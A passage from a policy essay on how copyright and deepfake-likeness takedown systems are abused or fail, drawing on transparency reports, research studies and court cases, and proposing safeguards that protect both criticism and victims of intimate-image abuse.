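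Urban and colleagues also studied a second sample, of 1,732 requests to Google Image Search, and judged 70.2 percent of them questionable. More than half of the sample came from one woman in Sweden, whom they call Ella Miller. She was in a dispute over modelling photographs of herself and complained mainly about forum posts that she considered defamatory, harassing or threatening. None of her requests was a proper copyright claim, so the researchers classed them all as questionable. Without them, the questionable share falls to 36.8 percent. But she may well have been a victim of harassment who used the copyright form because it was the quickest one available.

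The image sample is a better comparison for likeness claims than the main sample, because individuals and small businesses sent most of the requests. Excluding Miller's requests, about a quarter targeted social media, 15.6 percent targeted personal websites or blogs, and 7 percent targeted news sites. Miller sent her requests to an image search service, yet 91 percent of them concerned written text. Anyone designing a likeness form can presumably expect some people to use it to complain about articles that contain no fake of them.

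### Copies with false dates

The best-documented method of deliberate suppression is to make a critical article look plagiarized. Someone copies the article to another website, gives the copy an earlier date, and reports the real article as the copy. A reviewer who compares the two pages finds identical text and an earlier date on the fake, so the false copyright claim appears valid.

Mike Burgersburg wrote a blog criticising cryptocurrency companies. According to Masson, a company called UNFT News republished his articles with false dates, and the whole blog came down after multiple copyright complaints. Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) describes an attempt to remove an article criticising Mogul Press, which the author calls a fake PR firm. Someone had copied the article's text to support a fraudulent notice. The author believed this was part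 of an enormous campaign but did not know who was running it.

In April 2022 Shreya Tewari, a researcher at Lumen, published a study of more than 30,000 notices that appeared to use back-dated copies. Many of the targeted pages were news reports about alleged crimes or corruption. A follow-up on Lumen's site, *A Russian oligarch is still trying to erase himself from the internet*, reported that fraudulent notices were still arriving and sometimes succeeding. Its author suspected that the senders had faked some of the reported pages as part of a joint effort to remove one genuine article. In 2024, Lumen's *Takedowns* described a suspected reputation-management campaign against articles about a Russian Olympic athlete.

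A forged date is strong evidence that the sender knew the notice was false. It is much weaker evidence that the person the article is about was responsible, because a notice sent under an invented name doesn't show who paid for it. The count of thirty thousand notices also doesn't measure how many critics were silenced, because many notices could target the same article and Google could have rejected some.

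A leak in 2023 gave Forbidden Stories, a network of journalists who continue the work of threatened or murdered colleagues, nearly 50,000 internal documents from Eliminalia, a Spanish reputation firm. The network and its partner newspapers reported that the firm had worked for about 1,500 clients, some of whom had been convicted of crimes or were under investigation. Its staff used false identities and copyright complaints to get articles removed, and flooded search results with harmless stories about clients. Some clients may have had a good case for removal, but they didn't need forged complaints to make it. European law lets people ask search engines to delist certain outdated results about them, and someone acquitted ten years ago might reasonably want the report of the arrest to be harder to find.

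Court findings of bad faith are rare. In 2004 a federal judge in California ruled against Diebold, a voting machine maker that had sent copyright notices to stop people from publishing internal emails about problems with its machines. The judge found that Diebold had materially misrepresented its claim and suggested that it had used the law "as a sword to suppress publication of embarrassing content", as Urban and colleagues recount. Diebold's employees had written the emails, so the judge had to consider why people were publishing them as well as who owned them.

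Large-scale fraud can also be unrelated to criticism. In November 2023 Google sued two men it believed to be in Vietnam, accusing them of using at least 65 accounts to send false notices against more than 117,000 web addresses. According to the complaint, they were trying to push rival online shops out of Google's search results. The men never answered the lawsuit, and Google won by default in 2024.

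In October 2026, Media Nov Records, which posts AI-generated videos, claimed to own musician Samantha Shokin's recording of a nineteenth-century Bulgarian folk song. YouTube removed her video, gave her channel a copyright strike and rejected both of her appeals, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026). The company dropped its claim within minutes of an email from the news site 404 Media. The claim should have been easy to check, because Shokin's recording was five years old and Media Nov had existed for only a year.

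### ANI and the Indian YouTubers

In the best-known recent dispute involving commentators, the company did own the footage. In May 2025 the Indian YouTuber Mohak Mangal accused ANI, a news agency that supplies video to Indian broadcasters, of extortion. He said ANI had filed copyright strikes against his videos for using a few seconds of its footage, then demanded 4.5 to 5 million rupees for a licence before it would withdraw them. Other YouTubers reported similar demands. Three strikes can end a channel, so a creator may pay far more than a clip is worth to keep the channel.

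ANI replied that it was enforcing its copyright lawfully. It pays camera crews to film events, and a few seconds may be the only part of the footage that anyone wants. Many of the YouTubers earn money from their videos, and offering a licence is an ordinary way to settle a copyright dispute. The YouTubers' best answer is that Indian law permits "fair dealing" with copyrighted work for criticism, review and reporting on current events. Whether a clip qualifies depends on how the video uses it, not just on its length.

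ANI also sued Mangal for defamation over the video containing his accusation. At a hearing on 29 May 2025, Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court, who later let most of the posts about Gaurav Bhatia's shorts stay up, told Mangal to remove several passages, and Mangal agreed. The hearing did not settle whether his use of the footage was fair.

There is no good evidence that ANI sent the original strikes to suppress criticism. The videos were not about ANI, and the agency seems to have wanted money. But the strikes gave it power over people who comment on Indian politics, and the YouTubers could lose their channels before any court decided whether they had done anything wrong.

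### YouTube's figures

YouTube publishes unusually detailed data about its copyright tools. Anyone can use the public web form. The Copyright Match Tool, which finds copies of a claimant's videos, is open to more than three million channels. Large rights holders can use an "enterprise" form. In its copyright transparency report, YouTube gives these results for videos reported between July and December 2023:

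| | Public web form | Copyright Match Tool | Enterprise form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 86.30% | 94.93% | 98.60% |
| Rejected as abuse | 6.17% | 0.96% | 0.00% |
| Rejected as invalid | 6.48% | 4.04% | 1.34% |
| Protected by a copyright exception | 0.42% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| Removals that drew a counter-notice | 7.5% | 1.8% | 1.5% |

In 2025, abuse again made up more than 6 percent of web-form requests, over ten times the rate for the other removal tools, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders sent about 267,000 counter-notices, contesting 9.9 percent of web-form removals. Those figures imply about 2.7 million removals, so at least 160,000 requests must have been abusive.

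That number includes only failed attempts, because YouTube classes a request as abuse when its reviewers reject it as a deliberate and probably false claim of ownership. A request that used a back-dated copy to fool the reviewers would be in the "removed" row. YouTube says that abusers include political actors trying to censor speech, companies stifling criticism, and people trying to remove a competitor's videos, but it doesn't publish how many belong to each group.

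Critics should probably pay more attention to the row for copyright exceptions. YouTube gives the example of a company that tries to remove a video that uses excerpts from its commercial to criticise its business practices. The company owns the commercial, so this isn't abuse by YouTube's definition. YouTube kept a video up because of a copyright exception in only about one of every 240 web-form cases. Perhaps few of the requests involved criticism, but YouTube may also have removed many fair uses because claimants told its reviewers that they weren't fair.

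Few removed videos return through a counter-notice. In the 2023 data, YouTube forwarded only 21.4 percent of counter-notices to the claimant and rejected most of the others as incomplete or unconvincing. Some rejections were clearly right, since "I gave credit to the copyright owner" is not a legal defence. Claimants almost never sued after receiving a forwarded counter-notice, so YouTube would normally have restored the videos in those cases. If the 21.4 percent rate also holds for the web form alone, counter-notices reversed about 1.6 percent of removals made through the form.

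Content ID, YouTube's automated system for matching new uploads with reference files from approved rights holders, produced 2.5 billion claims in 2025. Uploaders disputed 0.51 percent of them and won about 8.7 million of those disputes, or 67 percent. Claimants also lose if they don't reply in time, so not all of those claims were mistakes. The figure also excludes wrong claims that were never disputed, so the true number of errors could be higher or lower.

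The stakes of a Content ID claim are usually smaller, because rights holders chose to collect the advertising money from more than 90 percent of the claimed videos, which left them online. But a mistake in one reference file can lead to claims against many videos. A news channel once uploaded public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover as its own, and Content ID then generated claims against everyone else who had used the footage, including NASA.

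Removal rates vary widely between companies. Microsoft accepted 99.71 percent of the 255 million links that copyright claimants asked it to remove from Bing's search results in the first half of 2026, counting only requests that met the legal requirements. Van der Sar writes in *Reddit's Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop* that Reddit removed about 55 percent of the items reported to it in the same period. Reddit may check notices more carefully, or it may receive worse ones. These percentages don't measure how many of the removals were correct.

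### Why so few people object

Urban and colleagues also surveyed or interviewed nearly three dozen platforms and senders. Only one reported receiving more than a handful of counter-notices a year, and some platforms that handled thousands of notices had received none. One company said its users were too frightened by the language of the notices to reply. Others hesitated to encourage users to object even when a notice was clearly wrong, because the user might then face a media company's lawyers.

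Having to give their name and address can also deter users from filing a counter-notice. One platform described cases in which allegedly abusive ex-husbands filed copyright complaints against their ex-wives' pictures to try to get the women's current addresses.

For *Privacy and Legal Automation* (2019), the Canadian law professor Jonathon Penney surveyed American internet users about copyright notices. Many respondents said that receiving a notice would make them more cautious about what they shared, and only a minority said they would challenge one they believed was wrong. They were mostly predicting their own behaviour, which people often do badly. Counter-notices are rare, however, which suggests that if anything they overestimated their willingness to challenge a notice.

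Many targets would gain little from objecting. In October 2008, YouTube removed several of John McCain's presidential campaign advertisements after copyright complaints. The law makes platforms wait ten business days before restoring material, which uses up much of the time left before a November election. A writer whose article disappears from Google's search results may never find out, because the law doesn't require search engines to notify the people whose pages they remove.

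Some counter-notices are dishonest. One rights holder told the researchers it had sent Google nearly 9,000 notices over two years and received seven counter-notices. Two corrected its mistakes. The other five came from Russian or Ukrainian torrent sites, whose operators knew it would not sue them there. So a procedure meant to protect innocent users can attract mainly people who do not fear a lawsuit, such as pirates abroad.

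### What carries over to likeness claims

The finding that open forms attract more abuse is the most likely to carry over to deepfake removal. YouTube reduces copyright abuse by limiting its strongest tools to people with a record of valid claims. It couldn't sensibly restrict deepfake removal in the same way, because the woman in Delhi needed help the first time she asked. A company could still limit the most powerful features, such as automatic removal of future matches, to claimants whose earlier requests had proved valid.

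Formal requirements probably won't deter many false claims. Seng, a law professor in Singapore, analysed three million notices that Google received between 2011 and 2015 and found that almost all met the formal requirements. Urban and colleagues found that web forms get senders to supply the required signatures and declarations but not to identify the material correctly. A sworn statement on a likeness form would make it easier to punish a liar later but would not help the platform decide whether the claim was true.

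The 6 percent abuse rate for copyright notices should not be applied to deepfake notices. It measures false claims of ownership, and a politician can usually report a satirical video of himself without making a false claim, because the face is his. If a platform counted abuse of its likeness form the way YouTube counts copyright abuse, it would include reports from people impersonating a politician but omit the politician's own reports of satire.

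A copyright claim can also be checked against an original work, though this doesn't always work, as back-dating and Shokin's case show. A deepfake of a speech that never happened has no original, and the original of a genuine bribery video is probably with the uploader. A post in Techdirt's *copyright abuse* archive similarly contrasts copyright with defamation, arguing that some copyright violations are obvious, but that platforms are not qualified to carry out the investigation needed to decide whether an accusation is false.

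The contrast is weaker for fair use. Deciding whether a critic may show part of a company's commercial requires judging purpose and context, much like deciding whether a synthetic video is parody. Platforms have had more than twenty years to learn to judge fair use, and the copyright data give little reason to think they now do it well.

Record companies will often leave a video online in return for the advertising money, a compromise that is mostly unavailable in likeness disputes. A politician is unlikely to accept a share of the revenue from a video that makes him look corrupt. Rijo (2026) reported in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* that YouTube offered no revenue share for likeness claims when it put them in the same menu as copyright claims in August 2026.

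Outside researchers would also find it harder to detect abuse of likeness takedown requests. Tewari could find the pattern of back-dated copies because Lumen generally publishes a copyright claimant's name and the domain of the targeted page. Lumen argues that the notices would be useless for detecting censorship without these details. But it hides the names of people who complain of defamation and restricts access to links to deepfake pornography. Although these limits protect victims from further exposure, they would also make it harder to notice if one politician were behind hundreds of requests.

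## What platform transparency reports and removal tests show

Platforms have the information that Lumen hides. Google, Meta, TikTok and X know who asked them to remove each post, what the post showed and whether they refused the request. All four publish removal figures, but they group the requests in ways that make misuse hard to see.

### Government requests to Google

Google publishes the most useful figures on removal requests from governments and courts. Maynard explains, on a site that makes the data searchable, that they show what kind of body made the request (such as a court, the police or an official), the stated reason, and what Google did about the items named. The reasons include defamation and "government criticism", so these figures are probably the closest any platform comes to publishing a count of officials' attempts to remove criticism.

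Counting removal requests alone can understate changes in how much content a government asks platforms to remove. Bangladesh's authorities sent Google 279 requests in the first half of 2025, and 181 of them (65 percent) concerned government criticism, according to The Daily Star's *Bangladesh made 279 requests for content removal in first half of 2025*. Requests were down 17 percent from 337 a year earlier, under the previous government, but the number of items named in them fell by 77 percent, from 4,470 to 1,023.

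The "government criticism" label doesn't prove misuse, because a post that criticises a government can also contain a fake video or a false accusation. The label also leaves out many attempts to remove criticism. For example, if a minister got a court to declare a bribery video defamatory, the request to remove it would probably be listed under defamation.

In *Three Things Worth Noticing in the Google Removal Request Data*, Maynard, a main author of the report's section on Greater China for a decade, finds that France, Germany, India and Brazil dominate the defamation requests. He describes them as large democracies whose courts regularly issue removal orders. The ranking for government criticism is very different, so anyone who used that ranking alone could badly underestimate how much criticism Indian claimants try to remove.

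India sent Google the second-largest number of removal requests in the first half of 2021, and the United States sent the seventh-largest, according to Google's *Our Content Removal Transparency Report for January to June 2021*. Those rankings are a poor guide to current requests because they predate the Sahyog portal and India's three-hour deadline. Even a current total for either country would combine requests about fraud and child abuse with requests about politics.

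Google leaves private requests out of this report and publishes separate figures for some of them, such as copyright notices. A politician, even a prime minister, who fills in a likeness form on YouTube is making a private request. But Rajat Sharma's injunction would presumably count as a court request, although it was Sharma, a television executive, who wanted the videos removed.

### What Meta, TikTok and X publish

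Meta reports how many items it has restricted in each country under local law, but not how many it refused to restrict. TikTok and X report how many government requests they received from each country and what share they acted on. Meta and TikTok publish how many posts they restored after removing them under their own rules, but only for broad categories. The nudity category, for example, combines ordinary pornography with posts that victims complained about.

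| Figures | Who asked | Reason | Refusals | Restorations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, government requests | Type of public body | Yes | Yes | No |
| YouTube, likeness complaints | No | No | No | No |
| Meta, local-law restrictions | Country only | In general terms | No | No |
| TikTok and X, government requests | Country only | Little or nothing | As an overall rate | No |

None of these figures shows whether the person who wanted the post removed was a politician, a film star or a private citizen.

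Totals can also mislead, as with the jump in Meta's restrictions in India, which the company attributed to copy-matching. X said in May 2025 that it had been ordered to block more than 8,000 accounts in India, according to *Video report on land earmarked for a data centre disappears from Instagram*. One account can contain thousands of posts, so X's number can't be compared with Meta's.

### How YouTube handles a likeness complaint

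Anyone can complain to YouTube about a realistic fake of their own face or voice. People who enrol in its likeness-detection tool also get help finding the fakes.

To enrol, a person submits a government ID and a short selfie video. YouTube uses the selfie video and images of the person's face from their own uploads to make a template, a mathematical description of the face. Software compares every new upload with the templates once. According to *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026), it doesn't search older videos. Possible matches go into a private list, which the person can filter by views or channel size. For each video, they can request removal on privacy grounds, make a copyright claim if the video reuses their own footage, or leave it online.

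YouTube's tool is supposed to find faces that AI has altered or generated, but the company warns that its results may also include genuine footage. YouTube won't remove genuine footage under its privacy rules for likenesses, but a minister could use the results to discover critical videos he hadn't known about and then try another way of removing them. His staff could do this for him, since a channel's managers and editors can file complaints, without a further identity check, on behalf of anyone enrolled through that channel.

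YouTube opened its likeness detection tool to members of its partner programme in October 2025 and to a pilot group of government officials, political candidates and journalists on 10 March 2026. Celebrities became eligible in April, whether or not they have a channel, according to YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026). In May the company extended the tool to everyone over 18 who owns or manages a channel, though not in every country, so most politicians with a channel can presumably enrol without joining the pilot. Macdonald (2026) reported in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* that YouTube added voice matching in September to make the results more accurate.

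The identity check, which the company presents as a protection against abuse, stops strangers from posing as the minister, but he can still report satire of himself.

When YouTube reviews a complaint about synthetic media, it considers:

- whether the content is altered or synthetic, and whether the uploader disclosed this
- whether the person is identifiable and the result realistic
- whether it contains parody, satire or other public interest value
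- whether it shows a public figure doing something sensitive, such as committing a crime or endorsing a product or candidate.

YouTube doesn't explain how much weight each factor gets. In the synthetic video of a minister stuffing banknotes into a hat, the realism and the recognisable face count towards removal, and the satire counts against it. The last factor presumably counts towards removal too, because the minister appears to be committing a crime. Satire about a corrupt politician usually shows him doing something corrupt, so this factor could count against a lot of legitimate satire, even though it makes sense for a fake confession meant to fool voters.

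In *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*, YouTube promised to preserve parody and satire "even when used to critique world leaders", but it hasn't published the figures needed to check whether it does.

YouTube may, at its discretion, let the uploader edit the video before it reviews the complaint. Since August 2026 a complaint can also lead to a "likeness claim", which can block the video completely but doesn't count as a strike against the channel. Labelling the video as AI-generated is not a sufficient defence.

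A YouTube uploader can dispute a likeness claim on four grounds: the person consented; the video is parody, satire or in the public interest; it was not altered or made with AI; or the person doesn't appear in it. Someone who had posted a genuine bribery video would say it was not altered or made with AI. If YouTube published how often public officials lost disputes on that ground, the figure would be the best available measure of how often powerful people get real videos blocked as fakes. But Rijo reports that the company has not disclosed what proportion of disputes succeed, how long they take or whether a human reviews every one.

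YouTube also said in August that it would show uploaders the name of the person who filed a likeness claim against their video. In its privacy guidelines, YouTube promises not to share a complainant's name with the uploader, so the two policies are hard to reconcile unless they cover different complaints. Knowing the claimant's name helps a critic whose video a politician has reported, but a victim of sexual deepfakes may not want the uploader to know that she complained.

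### YouTube's missing numbers and TikTok's new tool

YouTube has called the number of videos removed through its deepfake detection tool "very small" without giving a figure, according to eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities*. In March 2026, it said creators using the tool had flagged relatively few videos for removal. Amjad Hanif, a YouTube vice president, explained that most of what they found was "fairly benign or additive to their overall business", according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026).

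The small number of removals on YouTube is mildly reassuring, but it mostly reflects the behavior of creators, who may welcome silly AI videos from fans because they bring in viewers. A politician has much less reason to tolerate a video that makes him look corrupt. The small number could also mean that the software found few fakes, that people reported few of them, or that YouTube rejected many requests. YouTube declined to tell Axios who was in the political pilot, even when asked specifically about President Trump.

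TikTok announced the worldwide launch of a similar tool on 20 November 2026, ahead of elections in Italy, France and Greece in 2027. CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026) says it is for politicians and accounts with large followings. An outside service verifies their identity, and the tool then notifies them of possible fakes (Kitson, *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes*, 2026). The tool is too new to have produced any results, but a count of its requests and refusals would be especially useful because nearly everyone who uses it will have some power or fame.

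### What European law adds

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms must give uploaders a statement of reasons even when a post broke only the platform's own rules, according to ITIF's *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025). The uploader then has at least six months to appeal to the platform for free, and the platform can't use software alone to decide the appeal.

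An uploader who loses an appeal to the platform can go to an outside dispute body certified by a national regulator. The platform pays the fees if the uploader wins, so a satirist can get an independent opinion without hiring a lawyer. But the platform doesn't have to follow the decision, which can normally take up to 90 days and may come too late for a video about an election. People whose removal requests were refused, including victims of real deepfakes, can use the same procedures.

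Maynard's *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* distinguishes two kinds of public data produced under the DSA. Platforms publish periodic reports on the total notices they received, the content they acted on, and appeals and reversals, so the reports can give a restoration rate for a platform as a whole. Platforms also send their individual statements of reasons to a public database. In July 2026 the European Commission's search page listed 3,069,095,250 statements. Most have nothing to do with speech, since Google Shopping alone can remove hundreds of millions of product listings in a month, according to Maynard's *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*.

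A researcher looking for every removal of a supposed deepfake of a politician can start by filtering the database for "synthetic media", one of the content types in the European Commission's *API and Schema*. This excludes most shopping entries but leaves AI-generated spam and advertisements.

She can then look for a more specific code. *Transparency reports 2 categories names* (2025), a list published by the trading platform eToro, includes one for non-consensual items containing deepfakes or similar technology. This is the closest match, but a platform might instead file a deepfake of a minister under political misinformation, fraud or a breach of its own rules. The Commission's documentation also has a category for cyber violence against women, which could include many sexual deepfakes. Her totals could vary widely depending on which codes she chose.

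The database also records whether a removal began with a notice or with the platform's own checks, so she could exclude fakes that nobody had complained about. But she couldn't filter by the public role of the person shown or of the person who complained, because the database has no field for either. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes a free-text search, which she could use to look for a politician's name, but platforms are supposed to keep personal data out of their statements. She also couldn't watch the video to see whether it was satire.

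The website also limits searches to the past six months and displays only the first 10,000 results, of which she could export 1,000 by hand. She could avoid these limits by using the Commission's research interface or the full data files, but those contain the same fields.

The database can help count posts that platforms classified as synthetic, but it can't isolate complaints that a post is a deepfake, let alone false complaints. If a minister complained that a genuine bribery video was a deepfake and the platform removed it, the database would count the video as a deepfake. If the platform rejected the complaint and left the video up, it would file no statement, so the database can't provide a refusal rate either.

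More data wouldn't solve this. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025), by Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, covers 1.58 billion moderation actions by eight large social media platforms over eight months around the 2024 European Parliament election, but the platforms reported all of them themselves.

### A test of X with fake nude images

Researchers can also test a removal system by sending it requests and recording what happens. A team led by the University of Michigan did this on X and found that the platform left up the kind of material that fast takedown systems are meant to remove.

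For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Li, Zhang and colleagues used AI to make 50 realistic nude images of people who did not exist and posted them on X. They then posed as the people in the images and reported 25 as copyright infringement and 25 under X's policy against non-consensual nudity. They checked for three weeks whether X removed the images.

| | Copyright report | Non-consensual nudity report |
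|---|---|---|
| Images reported | 25 | 25 |
| Removed | 25, all within 25 hours | 0 in three weeks |
| Accounts temporarily suspended | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The sample was small, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. If X removed 11 percent of images reported for non-consensual nudity, it would fail to remove 25 in a row only about one time in twenty. That calculation assumes the images were independent, but they came from just five accounts. The researchers also limited how many people saw the posts, so X may respond better to an image that spreads widely or to a victim who complains repeatedly.

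X may have struggled partly because it allows consensual nudity and can't tell from an image whether the person agreed to its publication. But that is a reason to investigate a complaint rather than ignore it for three weeks. Hindi (2026) reports in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* that the study's lead author, Qiwei Li, concluded that X responds to legal pressure and not to its own policies. A victim can't always honestly file a copyright complaint, because the copyright in a photograph usually belongs to whoever took it. She also has to give her full name and address.

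The copyright half of the experiment should also worry critics, because someone who falsely claimed copyright in a critic's video might get it removed just as quickly. American copyright generally doesn't protect images that software made without a human author, so the 25 successful copyright claims may all have been invalid. Removing the images was a good result for the supposed victims, but X had no easy way to know whether the claims were valid.

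The researchers ran the test before platforms had to comply with the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The law backs victims' reports with legal pressure that X's form lacked, so repeating the test could show whether that pressure works. Li also warned that mandatory fast removal risks "collateral damage". Measuring that damage would require the opposite experiment, in which actors post genuine videos of themselves and report them as deepfakes. Nobody appears to have published one, and it would raise ethical problems because the researchers would have to lie to moderators and take up time that real victims need.

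### Why the visible error rate can be far too low

Counting the posts a platform restores can greatly underestimate wrongful removals, though it is the obvious method without such experiments. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts and 10 percent of the removals, or 1,000, are wrong. If uploaders successfully appeal one in ten of those, the platform restores 100 posts. It can then truthfully report that it reversed only 1 percent of its removals, even though 900 lawful posts are still offline.

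In general, the visible error rate is the true error rate multiplied by the share of wronged uploaders who get their posts back. Outsiders know the first number at best, so they have to guess the third to find the second. A visible rate of 1 percent is consistent with very different platforms:

| Wronged uploaders who get their post back | True error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 10% |
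| 1 in 50 | 50% |

The visible rate can rank platforms in the wrong order. If another platform wrongly removes 5 percent of posts and 40 percent of the affected uploaders appeal successfully, its visible error rate is 2 percent. This platform looks twice as bad as the first, although its actual error rate is half as high. A company could improve its published figures by making the appeal form harder to find.

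Counter-notices reversed about 1.6 percent of removals made through YouTube's copyright web form, according to an estimate from its 2023 data. If one in ten uploaders whose videos were wrongly removed got them restored this way, 16 percent of those removals would have been wrong. Nobody knows the actual rate, and some restorations are themselves mistakes.

Independent reviewers could avoid this problem by checking a random sample of removals, including those that nobody appealed. They would need to see the posts, under strict confidentiality for sexual images. If they checked 1,000 removals and found 100 mistakes, the true error rate would probably be between about 8 and 12 percent, whether or not the uploaders had appealed. They could also check a sample of refused requests to find out how often the platform had wrongly turned away a real victim.

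### The data that would make misuse measurable

A random sample would reveal the overall error rate, but not whether powerful people benefit more from the errors. For that, platforms would need to record and publish totals for these fields:

| Field | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Claimant's public role, in broad groups such as "official or candidate" | Whether powerful people make more bad requests or win more of them |
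| Who filed the request: the person, a representative or a government | Whether requests come from press offices and reputation firms |
| Legal or policy ground claimed, and the ground the platform accepted | Whether claimants use a likeness form to complain about defamation |
| Type of post: sexual, commercial, news, parody or other criticism | How many removals affect accountability speech |
| Whether the platform judged the post synthetic, and on what evidence | How often it relied on the claimant's word |
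| Decision, including refusals, and hours until removal | Refusal rates and delays for victims |
| Whether the uploader received notice, objected and won, and on what ground | How many mistakes never reach an appeal |
| Days offline before restoration | Whether a successful appeal came too late to matter |
| An anonymous code for each repeat claimant | Whether a few people send most of the bad requests |

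Figures that combine who made a request with what it concerned matter more than separate totals for each. A platform could report that officials made 2 percent of requests and that 5 percent of requests concerned parody, without showing that most of the officials' requests concerned parody. To show that, it would have to publish how many of the officials' requests concerned parody. If a group were so small that its figures might identify a victim of sexual deepfakes, the platform could merge it with another.

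Some of this would take work, particularly deciding what counts as criticism. But YouTube already checks the identity of people who enrol in likeness detection, and uploaders indicate on its dispute form whether a video is parody or genuine. It could start by publishing how many likeness claims the officials and candidates in its pilot have made, how many it rejected, and how many uploaders won disputes on each ground.

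## Safeguards for criticism and what they cost victims

Platforms and courts could fix several of these failures without waiting for better figures. One cause is that lawmakers often apply the same procedure to very different posts. India's two-hour deadline, for example, covers both a nude fake of a schoolgirl and a realistic morphed picture of a minister taking money. Delaying removal would protect the person who made the picture of the minister but hurt the girl.

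### A fast track for intimate images only

The simplest remedy is to give intimate images their own complaint form. The claimant states that the image shows them and that they did not agree to its publication. Software then checks the post for nudity or sexual content. If it finds either, the platform hides the post at once, a moderator confirms the decision within a day, and the platform blocks identical copies. If it finds neither, the complaint moves to a slower procedure, so a minister who used the form to report a bribery video would not get it hidden at once.

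The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms 48 hours to act on a notice. In comments on Miers's *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, the American law professor Eric Goldman lists what a careful platform would have to do in that time. It would have to find the item, establish who is in it and whether that person sent the notice, consider consent and any legal privilege, and then do the same for every copy. Goldman expects platforms to skip these steps and simply remove the post. A fast track would leave consent, the hardest question, for an appeal.

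Victims' advocates have a powerful case for removing reported images before reviewing the complaint. Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026) went through the reporting steps on seven large platforms and found that most keep a reported image visible during review. Their paper, *Mapping the Burden*, calls for platforms to remove the image on the victim's word and then offer a strong appeal. It argues that leaving a real victim's image online does far more harm than temporarily removing a lawful one.

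A victim also has to search every platform for the images herself, and her searches can push them higher in the results. In a 2025 memorandum to House members, Slade Bond, a former Justice Department official, recounted a mother's testimony that Snapchat took nearly nine months to remove AI-made nudes of her daughter, despite repeated requests. The National Network to End Domestic Violence warns in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law* that delay can threaten a victim's job, housing and safety.

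A rough calculation supports the advocates of removing images before checking them. Suppose platforms receive 1,000 reports of intimate images, of which 20 are false, and each takes a week to check. If platforms check first, the 980 real victims endure a total of 6,860 extra days of exposure. If platforms remove first, 20 lawful posts are offline for a total of 140 days. The advantage disappears if half the reports are false, which could well happen when politicians report embarrassing videos as deepfakes. This is a reason to remove first for reports of intimate images but not for politicians' reports of embarrassing videos.

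The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which campaigned for the Act, argues in *TAKE IT DOWN Act Now Law!* that because the Act resembles copyright law, "we already know it works". This is partly right, since the test on X by Li and colleagues suggests that legal pressure gets images taken down, but the copyright system also removes a good deal of lawful material.

The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs an American helpline for victims, called the Act's takedown provision "highly susceptible to misuse" and said it would probably be counterproductive for victims, according to Gizmodo's *Activists Warn Newly Passed Bill to Combat Deepfakes Will Cause Online Chaos*. False reports can harm victims directly, because they leave moderators less time for real ones.

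The main drawback of a narrow fast track is that it leaves out some victims. Software that looks for nudity may not flag a degrading picture of a clothed woman, or one of a woman without the headscarf she always wears in public. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of images that users asked X's chatbot to make, acknowledges that its reviewers may have missed culturally specific forms of intimacy. It recommends a dedicated reporting route for sexualised AI images, designed for private individuals as well as celebrities. The reporting form should therefore let claimants explain why an image is intimate and have it sent to a moderator the same day, even when the software finds no nudity.

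An intern who receives an explicit photograph from her senator is also harmed if she can't show it publicly. Goldman calls this the "Anthony Weiner problem", after a former congressman who sent sexual pictures to women. Platforms could preserve the original for a court or journalist to inspect, so she could still prove it exists.

### Deception, money and performers

For everything outside the fast track, a claimant should have to show that the post would deceive a reasonable viewer about something that matters, or that someone is using the claimant's likeness commercially. A fake nude doesn't need to pass this test, because it humiliates the person shown even when everyone knows it is fake. Under this test, Acharya Balkrishna's lawyers would have had to show how a sticker was deceptive, and most of the 33 entries on their list would probably have stayed online.

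"Commercial" needs a definition that covers using a person's face to sell hair oil but not earning advertising money from a popular joke. Kumar (2026), in *The Road Not Taken (Down)*, separates the direct exploitation of a celebrity's persona from uses that make people think the celebrity is connected with a product, and points out that the two claims require different evidence. A claimant could attach the sales page in the first case and the apparent endorsement in the second.

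Scam victims also need fast action. A platform can pause an advertisement and its payments within a day because it already knows who is paying. If the platform is wrong, the advertiser loses little, since it can run the advertisement the following week.

Performers have a good argument that this test is too narrow. An AI copy of a singer's voice can compete with her even when nobody thinks it is her. In 2023 an anonymous producer released "Heart on My Sleeve", sung by AI imitations of Drake and the Weeknd, and listeners could enjoy it knowing the voices were imitations. A voice actor has more to lose than a pop star, because a studio with a good copy of her voice may have no reason to hire her again. Copying a voice can also violate the performer's dignity. An actor may refuse a role because she finds the lines repugnant, and labeling the voice as AI-generated doesn't stop software from speaking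 those lines in her voice against her wishes.

A fair rule would therefore treat a replica as commercial when it replaces work that people would otherwise pay the performer to do. An album in a singer's voice would qualify even if it were free and carefully labelled, but a sketch mocking her last album would not, because its audience wants a joke about her rather than a substitute for her. Some cases will be difficult, such as a full-length parody song that people also enjoy as music, so the uploader should have a week to reply before the platform decides. That delay harms a singer whose fans are already sharing the copy, though money can repair more of that harm than it can for the woman in a sexual deepfake.

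Stronger likeness rights may also help large companies rather than the people depicted. When Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the American consumer group Public Knowledge warned that the NO FAKES Act could make it easier for big media and technology companies to exploit people's likenesses, and called the bill's takedown system "dangerously over-broad". An unknown actor may sign away the rights to her voice to get a first job, and the studio would then send the takedown notices instead of her. Lawmakers could limit how long such a licence lasts and let the performer object to particular uses.

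### Express protection for satire, news and disclosure

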